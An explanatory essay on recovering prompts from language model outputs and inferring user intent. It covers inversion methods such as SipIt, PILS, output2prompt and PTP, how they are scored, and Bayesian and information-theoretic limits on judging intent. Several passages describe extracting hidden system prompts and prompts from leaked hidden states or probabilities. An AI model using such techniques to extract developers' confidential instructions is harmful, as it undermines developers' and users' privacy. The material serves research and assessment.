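# Recovering the intent behind a prompt and tracing a model's output to its purpose

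## What it means to ask for the purpose behind an output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to reply to a person's typed request. Tracing an output means working back from the reply to the prompt and its writer's purpose. People trace outputs for different reasons and need different evidence to do it. A police officer who finds a worrying text on a laptop wants to know what the owner asked for and why. An engineer whose chat assistant gave a shop's customer bad advice mostly wants to know what to change in the system.

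For example, a model might write a short paragraph warning readers never to mix household bleach and ammonia, explaining that the mixture gives off toxic chloramine vapour, and advising anyone who has mixed them by accident to get into fresh air. The request could have come from a parent with a toddler, a teacher preparing a lesson, a novelist who needs a plausible accident, or someone who means harm. Because the warning has to name both ingredients, it gives the person who means harm the same information as the parent.

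In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, the company imagines 1,000 users who all ask which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Anthropic guesses that most of them are curious or asking for safety reasons and that some intend harm. It concludes that the model's reply is more like a policy towards everyone who might plausibly send those words than a choice about one person. The example is useful for tracing because it shows that many people can send the same sentence with different aims.

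### How the text comes about

The prompt is everything the model receives, and the user's message is often only part of it. A developer who builds an application on a model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's message and that the user may never see. For example, a shop that sells cleaning products might use a system prompt to tell its assistant to keep answers short and include a safety note with every product. The prompt can also include earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded documents and search results.

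Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then turns each token into a list of numbers and refines that list layer by layer (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). It refines the lists through attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's numbers and gives more weight to the tokens that matter more in context. In the sentence "The bleach leaked because it had a loose cap", attention can add information about the bleach to the numbers for "it". The hidden state is the set of numbers that represent the text so far at a given layer.

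From the final hidden state the network computes a next-token distribution, a probability for every token in the vocabulary given all the tokens before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far ends with "Never mix bleach with" and only three continuations are possible: "ammonia" at 0.7, "vinegar" at 0.2 and "other" at 0.1. The software can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so "vinegar" turns up about 7 times in a hundred instead of 20. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the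 computation for the next one, more than a hundred times for a hundred-word warning.

Chance can enter each time the model picks a word, which makes it harder to work backwards from the output. The same prompt can give different paragraphs, and a word may be there partly because it happened to be drawn. The finished text also leaves out the alternatives, so a reader who sees "ammonia" can't tell that "vinegar" had a probability of 0.2.

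The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the company adjusts the network's internal weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In posttraining, the company adjusts them further on example conversations and human rankings of answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from this history that the system merely predicts tokens and that talk of purpose is therefore out of place. That inference ignores posttraining and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Their argument leaves open whether outputs have purposes, but it means that the mechanics alone cannot settle the question.

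### Whose purpose

Someone who asks what the bleach paragraph is for might have any of four parties in mind: the user, the developer who wrote the system prompt, the company that trained the model, or the model itself.

The purpose behind an output most obviously belongs to the user, but even a single user's purpose has layers. Anthropic distinguishes a person's immediate desires, the specific outcome she wants from this exchange, from her final goals, the deeper objective behind the request. The parent's immediate desire is a few clear sentences she can stick to a cupboard door. Her final goal is to keep her child out of hospital. An investigator who establishes only the immediate desire has a correct but perhaps not very interesting finding.

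The developer's purposes can shape a text in ways the user cannot see. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose system prompt says: "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." A customer who asks about the storm gets a polite refusal that serves none of her aims. Anthropic reads the instruction as probably meant to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about flight delays. Similarly, if the bleach paragraph ends by recommending a particular brand of cleaner, the shop's system prompt is more likely to explain the recommendation than the parent's motives are. The developer and the user can also be the same person, as when a programmer builds an assistant for her own use.

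OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has aims for its models before any developer or user is involved, and it publishes them in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the latest revision on 29 October 2026, lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model's work within whatever room remains. "Human intent" therefore includes the intentions of OpenAI, developers and users, which may differ.

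Philosophers dispute whether a model has any purpose of its own, but either way, the purpose of the company that trained it is a poor substitute. OpenAI may have trained a model for safety, for example, without that being why the model gives a warning. Two remarks in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) support this. The company writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously, so it intends some separation between its purpose and what its models are doing. It also concedes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

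In the parent's case, all the purposes probably agree. They differ when the person who means harm types the request. He wants the names of the ingredients, the shop wants customers to use its products safely, and the company wants its model to give out useful safety information. One sentence serves all three purposes, so anyone asking about its purpose has to say whose purpose they mean.

### Three tasks under one word

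"Trace" can also refer to three different tasks. Recovering the prompt means producing the words the model received, or something close to them. Recovering the intent means correctly stating what the person meant to achieve. Explaining the output means identifying the factors that led the model to produce this text and not another. The bleach paragraph shows how far each task can succeed while the others fail.

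Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from an output, but even the exact prompt can leave the intent unclear. If a complete log shows the message "Write a short warning about mixing bleach and ammonia," the investigator still can't tell what the user intended, because all four people could have typed it. Adding "for my novel" would help, but it would only be a claim about intent, and Anthropic points out that Claude typically cannot verify what users claim about themselves or their intentions. OpenAI similarly concedes that its assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer. The log doesn't explain the output either. A different model given the same message might have left out the advice about fresh air, and so might the same model if sampled again.

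Knowing a user's intent doesn't always reveal the prompt or explain every part of the output. Suppose a parent says she wanted a model's paragraph about household chemicals to make her babysitter careful. She no longer remembers whether she asked for a note about cleaning products or asked what happens when bleach meets ammonia, and she never saw the system prompt. If the paragraph includes an odd line about swimming-pool chlorine, her intent doesn't explain it. The developer may sell pool supplies, or the training text may have contained many warnings that mention both household cleaners and pool chlorine.

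An explanation, finally, can be excellent and give no access to the intent. Imagine an engineer with full access to the network who shows exactly how the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the prompt, together with weights shaped by posttraining, led to the warning. If the parent and the would-be poisoner sent identical prompts, the engineer's account is identical for both. The model has no contact with the user except through the prompt, so once the prompt is fixed, the probability of any given output is the same whatever the user had in mind. By Bayes' rule it follows that

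P(intent | prompt, output) = P(intent | prompt)

Once we have the full prompt, the output adds no evidence about intent. The equation holds for a given model and settings, and only if "prompt" includes everything the model received, such as stored memories of earlier conversations. It also fails if the user asked for six versions and kept this one, because her choice is evidence of what she wanted. We can sometimes explain much of an output's wording without knowing the prompt. If the paragraph matches a public safety leaflet in the training data word for word, the match explains much of the wording, but many different requests could have produced it.

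The tasks are still related, because a recovered prompt is often the best evidence of intent that anyone will get, and some wordings rule out many possible intents. Anthropic contrasts its question about household chemicals with a request for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, and wants Claude to be more hesitant about the second because that request is for more unambiguously harmful information. But intent has to be inferred from the wording, and that inference can go wrong in its own ways even when a method recovers the wording well.

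### Causes, explanations and motives

"Why did the model write this?" is ambiguous in another way, because not every answer to a "why" question gives somebody's reason. A cause is an event or condition that brings something about. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, and facts about causes are the most familiar kind. A motivating reason is narrower. It is a consideration that an agent sees as favoring an action and acts on. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) gives the example of someone who oversleeps and misses a lecture. The oversleeping caused his absence, and the fact that he overslept explains it, but it wasn't his motivating reason, because he didn't consider it and see it as a reason to stay away. If he then goes to his doctor because he constantly oversleeps, the oversleeping is a motivating reason for the visit.

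What explains an action can differ from the agent's motivating reason for it, even when the agent acts deliberately. *Reasons for Action*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses Othello as an example. His jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona, but he takes her supposed infidelity to favour killing her. The entry also distinguishes a goal, which is what the agent wants to bring about, from a motivating reason, which is a consideration that seems to the agent to favour the act. The parent's goal is to keep her child safe, and her motivating reason for asking is that the two bottles stand next to each other under the sink. Philosophers disagree about how motivating reasons relate to causes. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason is a desire paired with a belief, and that the pair explains an action by causing it. Later critics such as Jonathan Dancy reply that people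 are usually moved by a fact, or a supposed fact, about the world and not by a state of their own minds.

Sandis distinguishes structuring causes of a machine's behaviour, which lie in how someone programmed it, from triggering causes, which lie in the environment where it operates. The nearest equivalents for a language model are its training and its prompt. Together they provide explanatory reasons for the advice about fresh air. For example, posttraining may have favoured answers with practical safety information, and the prompt mentioned an accident. A first-aider who gives the same advice also has a motivating reason, which is that a person who has breathed the vapour needs clean air. These explanatory reasons don't settle whether the model has a motivating reason too, which is the question Sandis asks about robots.

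## Recovering the prompt from an output

Researchers call the reconstruction of a prompt "inversion". It is an inverse problem, in which the investigator has the result of a process and wants the input. Such problems are hard when many inputs give the same result, or when very different inputs give results that barely differ. How well inversion works depends mostly on what the investigator starts with. The model's hidden states hold the most information about the prompt, the next-token distributions hold almost as much, and the finished text holds far less.

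### Hidden states

One might expect a network to lose some of the prompt along the way. Attention blends many tokens into one list of numbers, and other steps rescale that list and discard its original size. Two prompts could then end up with the same hidden state, and nobody could tell which one the model had received. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Their theorem is that a transformer, the standard design for language models, is almost surely injective, which means that different prompts give different hidden states:

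if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here s and s′ are two prompts, θ stands for the weights of the trained network, and r is the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

The theorem assumes that the network processes text from left to right, so that each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, and that it has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The network's components must be real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness that attention and the usual activation functions have. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. "Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights, so with probability 1 over that draw, the theorem holds for every prompt.

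The proof considers the squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set is like a curve on a sheet of paper, which has no area, so a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the distance being zero everywhere by constructing one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ at some early token, for instance, they set one attention head so that the last position draws its information almost entirely from that token. Training doesn't undo the result, because a gradient-descent step stretches and bends the space of possible weights without flattening a region that has volume into one that has none. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum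 length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

Somebody could still build a model that breaks the rule, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting numbers. Rounding the weights to save memory also falls outside the proof, because rounding isn't smooth. In practice, two states could also differ by too little for a computer to register, so Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts in several models. Among about 5 billion pairs, they found none closer than their threshold of one millionth. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collision among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the weights to eight or four bits produced no collisions either.

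Even if each state belongs to only one prompt, there are too many possible prompts to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, instead recovers the prompt one token at a time, from left to right. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs candidate tokens through the network until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the process for each later position. For a prompt that begins "Write a short warning", it would find "Write", then "Write a", then "Write a short". This takes at most 50,000 trials per position, or a million for 20 tokens. In practice SipIt needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

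On GPT-2 Small, an early open model, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, averaging 28 seconds each. Trying the candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt. Ten of the 100 prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the prompt making sense. SipIt also made no errors on ten-token prompts to two larger models with rounded weights. In theory, it tolerates noise in the observed states as long as the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

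SipIt needs the network's weights and the hidden states at every position of the prompt. An attacker might get the states from a leaked cache or from a service that spreads one network over several machines. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle to recover the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

The theorem applies to hidden states, not to the text a model samples. Suppose that, after the words "Never mix bleach with", one prompt gives "ammonia" a probability of 0.70 and a slightly different prompt gives it 0.68. The two hidden states differ, as the theorem requires, but the model will usually write "ammonia" with either prompt. By Bayes' rule, seeing the word multiplies the odds in favour of the first prompt by 0.70/0.68, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. A longer text provides more evidence,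 but some words may favour the first prompt and others the second. Always choosing the most probable token doesn't help, because it gives "ammonia" both times. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an extreme case in which "3-1" and "1+1" both lead to the answer "2". Nobody can tell from the "2" alone which one the user typed.

### Next-token distributions

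Some services let developers see the probabilities behind each token. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to recover prompts from those probabilities. To check whether the probabilities held information about earlier words, they first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the next-token distribution before and after. The exact probabilities differed even when the replaced word was far back in the passage and the likely next tokens had hardly changed. Much of the difference lay in very unlikely tokens, which a sampled text would almost never contain.

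They then trained a second model, an inverter, on 2.33 million prompts. For each prompt, the inverter received the probabilities that the target model assigned to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and had to produce the prompt. The inverter was a version of T5, an existing model that turns one text into another. Morris and colleagues cut the list of probabilities into 42 pieces that T5 could process like words. The inverter recovered 23% of the test prompts word for word for Llama 2 Chat and 27% for the base version of Llama 2, which has no posttraining. Recovery was poor unless the inverter received almost all of the probabilities.

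The inverter can recover the form of a question but get every name wrong. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck must have won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter produced a question about whether *The Catcher in the Rye* must have won the Pulitzer Prize in the year it came out. The probabilities favoured neither title, so the wrong one probably came from what T5 had learned in its own training.

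An investigator may be able to get the probabilities even from a service that doesn't publish them. Some services offer a setting called logit bias, which raises the score of a chosen token before the model picks one. The investigator can search for the smallest increase that makes a token come first, which shows how far it was behind the leading token. Repeating this for 32,000 tokens takes many queries, and Morris and colleagues used only one distribution per prompt, the one for the first token of the answer.

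Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to use many more. Their method, PILS, relies on the fact that most of the numbers in a distribution are redundant. The network computes the whole distribution from a final hidden state h, a list of D numbers, and D is much smaller than the vocabulary. Each token i has a fixed list of D weights, wᵢ, and its log-probability is

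log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the log-probability of another token j removes Z:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each such difference is a linear equation in the D unknown numbers of h, so D independent differences are enough to determine h, and h determines the probabilities of all the other tokens. Every distribution the model can produce therefore lies in a D-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. Someone who doesn't know the weights can still recover a linear transformation of h that keeps all its information. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, about 4,600 probabilities would be enough, based on an outside estimate of D.

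Together with the injectivity theorem, this means that, in principle, an exact distribution normally identifies the prompt, just as the hidden state does. Information is irreversibly lost only when the software picks a token.

The compression let Nazir and colleagues give their inverter the distributions for 16, 32 or 64 successive tokens of the answer. Later tokens help because models tend to echo their prompts, and may not echo the end of a prompt until well into the answer. In one case the inverter recovered the prompt's word "afraid" only after the model had produced "fear".

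PILS had its most striking result on requests to Llama 2 Chat for computer code. These requests differed from the prompts in the inverter's training data, and PILS recovered 60% of them exactly, compared with 17% for the previous best method, output2prompt. But output2prompt uses only text, so PILS had much richer evidence. The best earlier inverter that used probabilities recovered 8%. PILS recovered only 3% from a single distribution, so the improvement comes almost entirely from using more of the answer. The recovery rate of one version of PILS, trained on 16 tokens of each answer, rose from 23% to 57% when it received 32 tokens in the test.

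The 60% is also the high end of the range. On a set of conversational prompts, many of them with toxic content, the best version recovered 13%. On code prompts to Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model than Llama 2 Chat, PILS recovered 22%. Nazir and colleagues suspect that the newer model's more thorough posttraining makes it harder to invert. Their inverter also did much worse than output2prompt when it was trained on Llama 2's probabilities and tested on answers from Mistral 7B, another company's model, possibly because it relied on quirks of Llama 2.

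### Text alone

Usually an investigator has only the output's text. Morris and colleagues also tested that case, with an inverter they trained on Llama 2 Chat's answers, and it recovered none of the test prompts exactly. Output2prompt, which Collin Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2024, is also a trained version of T5, but it does better by using many answers to the same prompt. According to *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024), output2prompt's training data consisted of 30,000 prompts with 64 answers each, or 1.92 million queries to the target model.

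Having several answers makes the prompt easier to recover because the prompt shapes all of them, while chance affects each one differently. Li and Klabjan illustrate this with a prompt about start-up ideas. When they asked GPT-3.5 to infer the prompt from one answer, its guess included "customer service" and "data analytics", which appeared in that answer but not in the prompt. With five answers, GPT-3.5 left those details out and recovered more of the real request.

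The full method needs only five answers and no training. GPT-3.5 proposes five candidate prompts, and the software runs each one and measures how many words the new answer shares with the original five. GPT-3.5 then describes how the new answer differs from the originals and revises the candidate accordingly. After five rounds, the software selects the candidate whose answer matches best. The whole process takes about 230 queries. The method can use only what the answers contain. For example, one system prompt told the model to act as an artist who uses keyboard characters to draw any object the user names, without explanation. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat, so the method recovered a request to draw a cat.

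Ye and colleagues start from the idea that the target model has already learned how prompts and answers go together, so a new inverter needn't learn this from scratch. Giving the model an answer and asking it for the prompt works badly. Their method, Inv2A, trains an encoder to turn one or more answers into numbers in the form the target model normally receives for a prompt. The target model, with its weights unchanged, then writes out the prompt from those numbers. In the first stage of training, the encoder learns to give similar numbers to different answers from the same prompt, which reduces the effect of chance. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers and prompts. Across eight sets of user prompts, Inv2A recovered an average of 10.4% of prompts exactly, against 4.0% for output2prompt. Inv2A works only for models whose weights are available.

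Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, change the goal as well as the method. They don't require the recovered prompt to be the one that somebody typed. It only has to belong to the preimage of the output, which they define as

𝒳_y = { x : S(P_f(· | x), y) ≤ ε }

In this formula y is the output, x is any possible prompt, and P_f(· | x) is the distribution of answers that the target model f gives to x. S measures how far those answers are from y, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match. The definition only works if smaller values of S mean a closer match, although Suhail and colleagues call S a similarity measure. The preimage therefore depends on the investigator's choice of S and ε. The preimage of the bleach warning might contain only a handful of prompts if S compares exact words and ε is small, but it would contain hundreds of ways to ask about bleach and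 ammonia if S compares meaning and ε is large.

Any method that names one prompt has to choose among the members of the preimage. Bayes' rule shows what the choice depends on:

P(prompt | output) ∝ P(output | prompt) × P(prompt)

The first factor on the right comes from the target model. The second is the probability of the prompt before anyone has seen the output, which the recovery method has to supply. In output2prompt, it comes largely from T5's training and the 30,000 example prompts. In Li and Klabjan's method, it comes from which requests are probable under GPT-3.5. When an output fits several prompts equally well, the second factor decides which one is recovered, so the method will tend to return a common prompt in place of an unusual one.

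Suhail and colleagues try to rely on the target model as much as possible. Their inverter uses previous-token prediction (PTP), meaning it predicts each token from the ones after it. To create training data, they have the target model write a sequence of up to 256 tokens from each token in its vocabulary, which has about 150,000 tokens for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. They reverse these sequences and train a new model of the same design from scratch to continue them. To teach it what real prompts look like, they take 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, have the target model answer them, and train the new model on each prompt and answer together, again in reverse. To recover a prompt, they give the new model a reversed answer and reverse its continuation.

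The first stage of training is essential, since a model trained only on the 400 real prompts failed to learn the task. PTP needs only one answer from the target model and no access to its weights or probabilities, but matching individual tokens requires the target's vocabulary.

Because PTP samples its prompts, it can also roughly show the preimage. Suhail and colleagues took an answer to the prompt "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" and sampled seven reconstructions. One matched the original exactly. Others asked about the strengths and weaknesses of competitors' pricing, or for a list of pricing strategies to compare. Someone who had only the answer could not tell which of the seven was the real prompt.

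### Scoring a recovered prompt

Papers on inversion use several scores, which often disagree. To see why, suppose the original prompt is "Write a short warning about mixing bleach and ammonia". One method returns "Write a short warning about mixing bleach and vinegar", and another returns "Explain briefly why bleach and ammonia shouldn't be combined". The table gives the scores for each, calculated over words instead of tokens for simplicity.

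| Metric | What it measures | "... bleach and vinegar" | "Explain briefly why ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the whole prompt is identical | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | Shared words, in any order | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | Shared runs of one to four words | 0.86 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of shared words in the same order | 0.89 | 0.33 |

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recovered words that are in the original) and recall (the share of original words that the method recovered). Eight of the nine words match in the first case, so precision and recall are both 8/9. The vinegar version does far better on all three partial scores, although it has the wrong chemical and the other version means almost the same thing as the original.

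Cosine similarity is an attempt to measure meaning instead. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, u and v, and the score is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Papers usually multiply it by 100. BERT F1 is a similar score that compares the prompts piece by piece, and some researchers also ask a language model to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing.

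Bad reconstructions get high cosine similarity scores. Morris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a few worked examples and asked them to work out prompts from the most probable next tokens. Neither model got any prompt exactly right, and their reconstructions shared few words with the originals but still scored between 75 and 79. The inverter that worked from text alone also got none right, and it scored 90. A score in the high seventies may therefore mean little more than that both texts are requests to a chatbot. The score also depends on the embedding model. The same prompts recovered by Li and Klabjan scored 90.1 with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 71.2 with a newer one. Nazir and colleagues left cosine similarity out of their results because all the scores were too high to distinguish between methods.

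The gap between wording and meaning is clearest in system prompts. Ye and colleagues tested output2prompt and Inv2A on 500 of them. Output2prompt recovered none exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 91.41, and Inv2A recovered two (0.40%), with a similarity of 92.78. On user prompts, output2prompt recovered 4% exactly even though its similarity was much lower, at 77.05. The system prompts were long, which makes an exact match unlikely, and GPT-3.5 had written all of them, which probably makes them resemble one another.

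PILS also recovered system prompts poorly. Its BLEU score was 79 out of 100 on ordinary prompts to Llama 2 Chat but between 8 and 11 on two sets of system prompts. Developers' hidden instructions are one of the main targets of inversion, so the results on ordinary prompts make the methods look more useful than they are.

A recovered prompt can be close in meaning to the original and still miss an important part of the request. In one of Suhail and colleagues' examples, the user asked for the reason behind a pattern in the options market and for a simple trading strategy "with code". The recovered prompt covered the same pattern and how to exploit it in trading, but omitted the request for code.

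PTP's results also need careful reading. On prompts to the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, Suhail and colleagues report an "exact" score of 64.77 and a token F1 of 63.64. They define an exact match as a recovered prompt identical to the original. An identical prompt has a token F1 of 100, so if 64.77% of the prompts were identical, the average F1 would be at least 64.77. The "exact" score therefore isn't the percentage of prompts that PTP recovered. Their scores for output2prompt have the same problem, at 25.44 for "exact" and 21.00 for F1. Perhaps both metrics count the tokens that match position by position, in which case one extra word near the start would misalign everything after it. PTP does seem to recover many prompts almost word for word, since a large group of its reconstructions score close to the maximum on every metric.

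The conditions of the test were also favourable. Qwen3-0.6B is much smaller than the models behind commercial assistants, the prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, and the 100 test prompts came from the same collection as the 400 training prompts. When Suhail and colleagues used PTP on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which has a different vocabulary, the "exact" score fell to 17 and token F1 to 12. Cosine similarity fell only from 86 to 84, so that score alone barely shows the drop.

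Suhail and colleagues also run what they call a closed-loop evaluation, which doesn't depend on the recovered prompt's wording. They give the recovered prompt to the target model and compare the new response with the original one. This directly tests whether the prompt belongs to the preimage. The table shows their scores, out of 100, for three methods on Qwen3-0.6B. The output2prompt row is for the version with the most training data.

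| Method | Prompt BLEU | Prompt cosine | Response BLEU | Response cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 63.1 | 86.1 | 64.9 | 88.1 |
| Output2prompt | 40.6 | 89.4 | 33.6 | 86.2 |
| Reverse prompt engineering | 2.4 | 65.3 | 14.4 | 88.8 |

PTP's prompts reproduce the wording of the original responses far better than the other methods' prompts do. On cosine similarity the three methods are almost level, with reverse prompt engineering slightly ahead even though its prompts look least like the originals. Very different prompts may produce responses with much the same meaning, which would mean that the preimage really is large. Cosine similarity could also be too high for responses for the same reasons that it is too high for prompts. It would help to run the original prompt a second time and score that response too. Because of sampling, even the true prompt may not reproduce the original response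 exactly, so its score would show how well a recovered prompt could possibly do.

A prompt that passes the closed-loop test can be useful even if nobody typed it. Li and Klabjan recovered prompts from marketing plans, video game designs and song lyrics, adapted them to new subjects, and asked college students to compare the results with texts from standard templates. The students preferred the results from the recovered prompts in 66 of 84 votes. But a police officer who wants to know what a laptop's owner asked for needs the actual words, though even those wouldn't settle what the owner intended. The closed-loop test can't identify the actual words, because any other prompt that produces a similar response would also pass.

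## Inferring a person's intent from a prompt or an output

Once an investigator has somebody's prompt, or a good guess at it, there is still the question of why they wrote it. The simplest model of how a text comes about has two steps. A person with some intent writes a prompt, and the model turns the prompt into an output:

intent → prompt → output

Either step can lose information about the intent. Information theory limits how much an investigator can get back.

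### How much information survives

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a request for the bleach warning is equally likely to come from a parent, a teacher, a novelist or someone who means harm. The uncertainty about the intent, H(intent), is then two bits. The mutual information I(intent; prompt) is the average number of bits by which seeing the prompt reduces that uncertainty. The data-processing inequality states that

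I(intent; output) ≤ I(intent; prompt)

The proof is short. We can split the information that the prompt and output together carry about the intent in two ways:

I(intent; prompt) + I(intent; output | prompt) = I(intent; output) + I(intent; prompt | output)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero, because the output adds no evidence about intent once we have the full prompt. The second term on the right can't be negative, so I(intent; output) can't be larger than I(intent; prompt). Cleverer analysis can't get around this limit, because anything an investigator computes from the output is another step in the chain.

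If all four people type the same sentence, neither the prompt nor the output carries any information about who typed it. If only the novelist adds "for my novel", the prompt identifies the novelist a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three possibilities. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits, so the prompt carries 0.81 bits. If the model ignores the remark and answers as it would have without it, the output still carries no information about who typed the prompt.

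The chain assumption fails when the intent can affect the output without going through the prompt. For example, a chat service might store a note from last week that a user is writing a thriller. She types only the bare request, and the model sets its warning in her heroine's kitchen. The output then reveals more about her intent than her message does. The inequality holds again if we count the stored note as part of the prompt:

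I(intent; output) ≤ I(intent; message, memory)

The chain assumption also fails if the user edits the text afterwards, because some of the words are then her own.

Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose there are M possible intents and an investigator uses some evidence E to guess which is the right one. If Pₑ is the probability of a wrong guess, then

h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(intent | E)

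where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. When all four people type the same sentence, H(intent | E) is two bits and Pₑ must be at least 75%, which is the error rate of blind guessing. When the novelist identifies herself, the minimum falls to about 24%. Even the best guesser can't achieve that here. She always recognises the novelist but has to pick one of the other three at random, so she is wrong half the time. Fano's inequality rules out error rates below 24% without promising that anyone can get that low.

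A low error rate can also be worthless when the intent in question is rare. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, somebody who always guesses "harmless" is wrong only 0.1% of the time but never catches a malicious one. It is more useful to know how likely a particular suspicion is to be right.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule answers that question most simply in terms of odds:

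odds of malice after seeing the output = likelihood ratio × odds of malice before

The likelihood ratio is P(output | malice) / P(output | no malice). Suppose that one bleach request in 1,000 is malicious and that a particular output is five times as likely if the request is malicious as if it is not. The odds of malice were 1 to 999 before seeing the output and are 5 to 999 after, which is a probability of 5/1,004, or about 0.5%. Reaching 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 999, and 90% would take 8,991.

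For example, suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are malicious, and that half of the malicious requests and a tenth of the others lead to this kind of output. The output then appears 500 times for malicious users and 99,900 times for everyone else, so anyone who treats it as a sign of malice will accuse about 200 innocent people for each guilty one.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented and covers everyone who sends such a request. If the police already have good reason to think there is a 10% chance that a laptop's owner was planning a poisoning, the same output raises that probability to 36%.

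The likelihood ratio of an output is an average of the likelihood ratios of the prompts that might have produced it:

LR(output) = Σ P(prompt | output, no malice) × LR(prompt)

Suppose that 80% of the harmless users who received this output typed a sentence that malicious users are equally likely to type, which gives it a ratio of 1. The other 20% typed a sentence that malicious users are 21 times as likely to type. The output's ratio is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5. Finding the first sentence in the log would return the probability of malice to 0.1%, while finding the second would raise it to about 2%. An output can therefore look more suspicious than the prompt behind it, which is a good reason to recover the prompt before drawing conclusions about the person.

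### What makes the evidence stronger

Some wordings are much stronger evidence of intent than others. A request to combine bleach and ammonia "so that my flatmate won't notice" would have a very high likelihood ratio in favor of harmful intent, because hardly anybody with a harmless aim would write it. A stated harmless aim is much weaker evidence, because people with harmful aims can state one too.

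Follow-up questions help reveal intent because each one is another prompt. A parent might ask what to do if a child has breathed the vapour, while someone else might ask how long the vapour takes to fill a closed bedroom. On average, someone who reads the follow-up knows at least as much about the intent as someone who saw only the first message. An assistant can also ask what the information is for.

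Likelihood ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent given the person's intent. Three such pieces with ratios of 5, 10 and 20 give a combined ratio of 1,000, just enough to pass 50% in the bleach example. Three angry messages from the same evening aren't likely to be independent, so they should probably count as closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

A longer conversation history provides more evidence, but also more chances to find something that looks bad. Suppose one in every 1,000 messages from innocent people looks sinister out of context, and treat the messages as independent. An innocent person who has sent 3,000 messages then has a 95% chance of having sent at least one that looks sinister. An investigator who reads all 3,000 and presents only the worst has found something that most innocent people's histories of that length would also contain.

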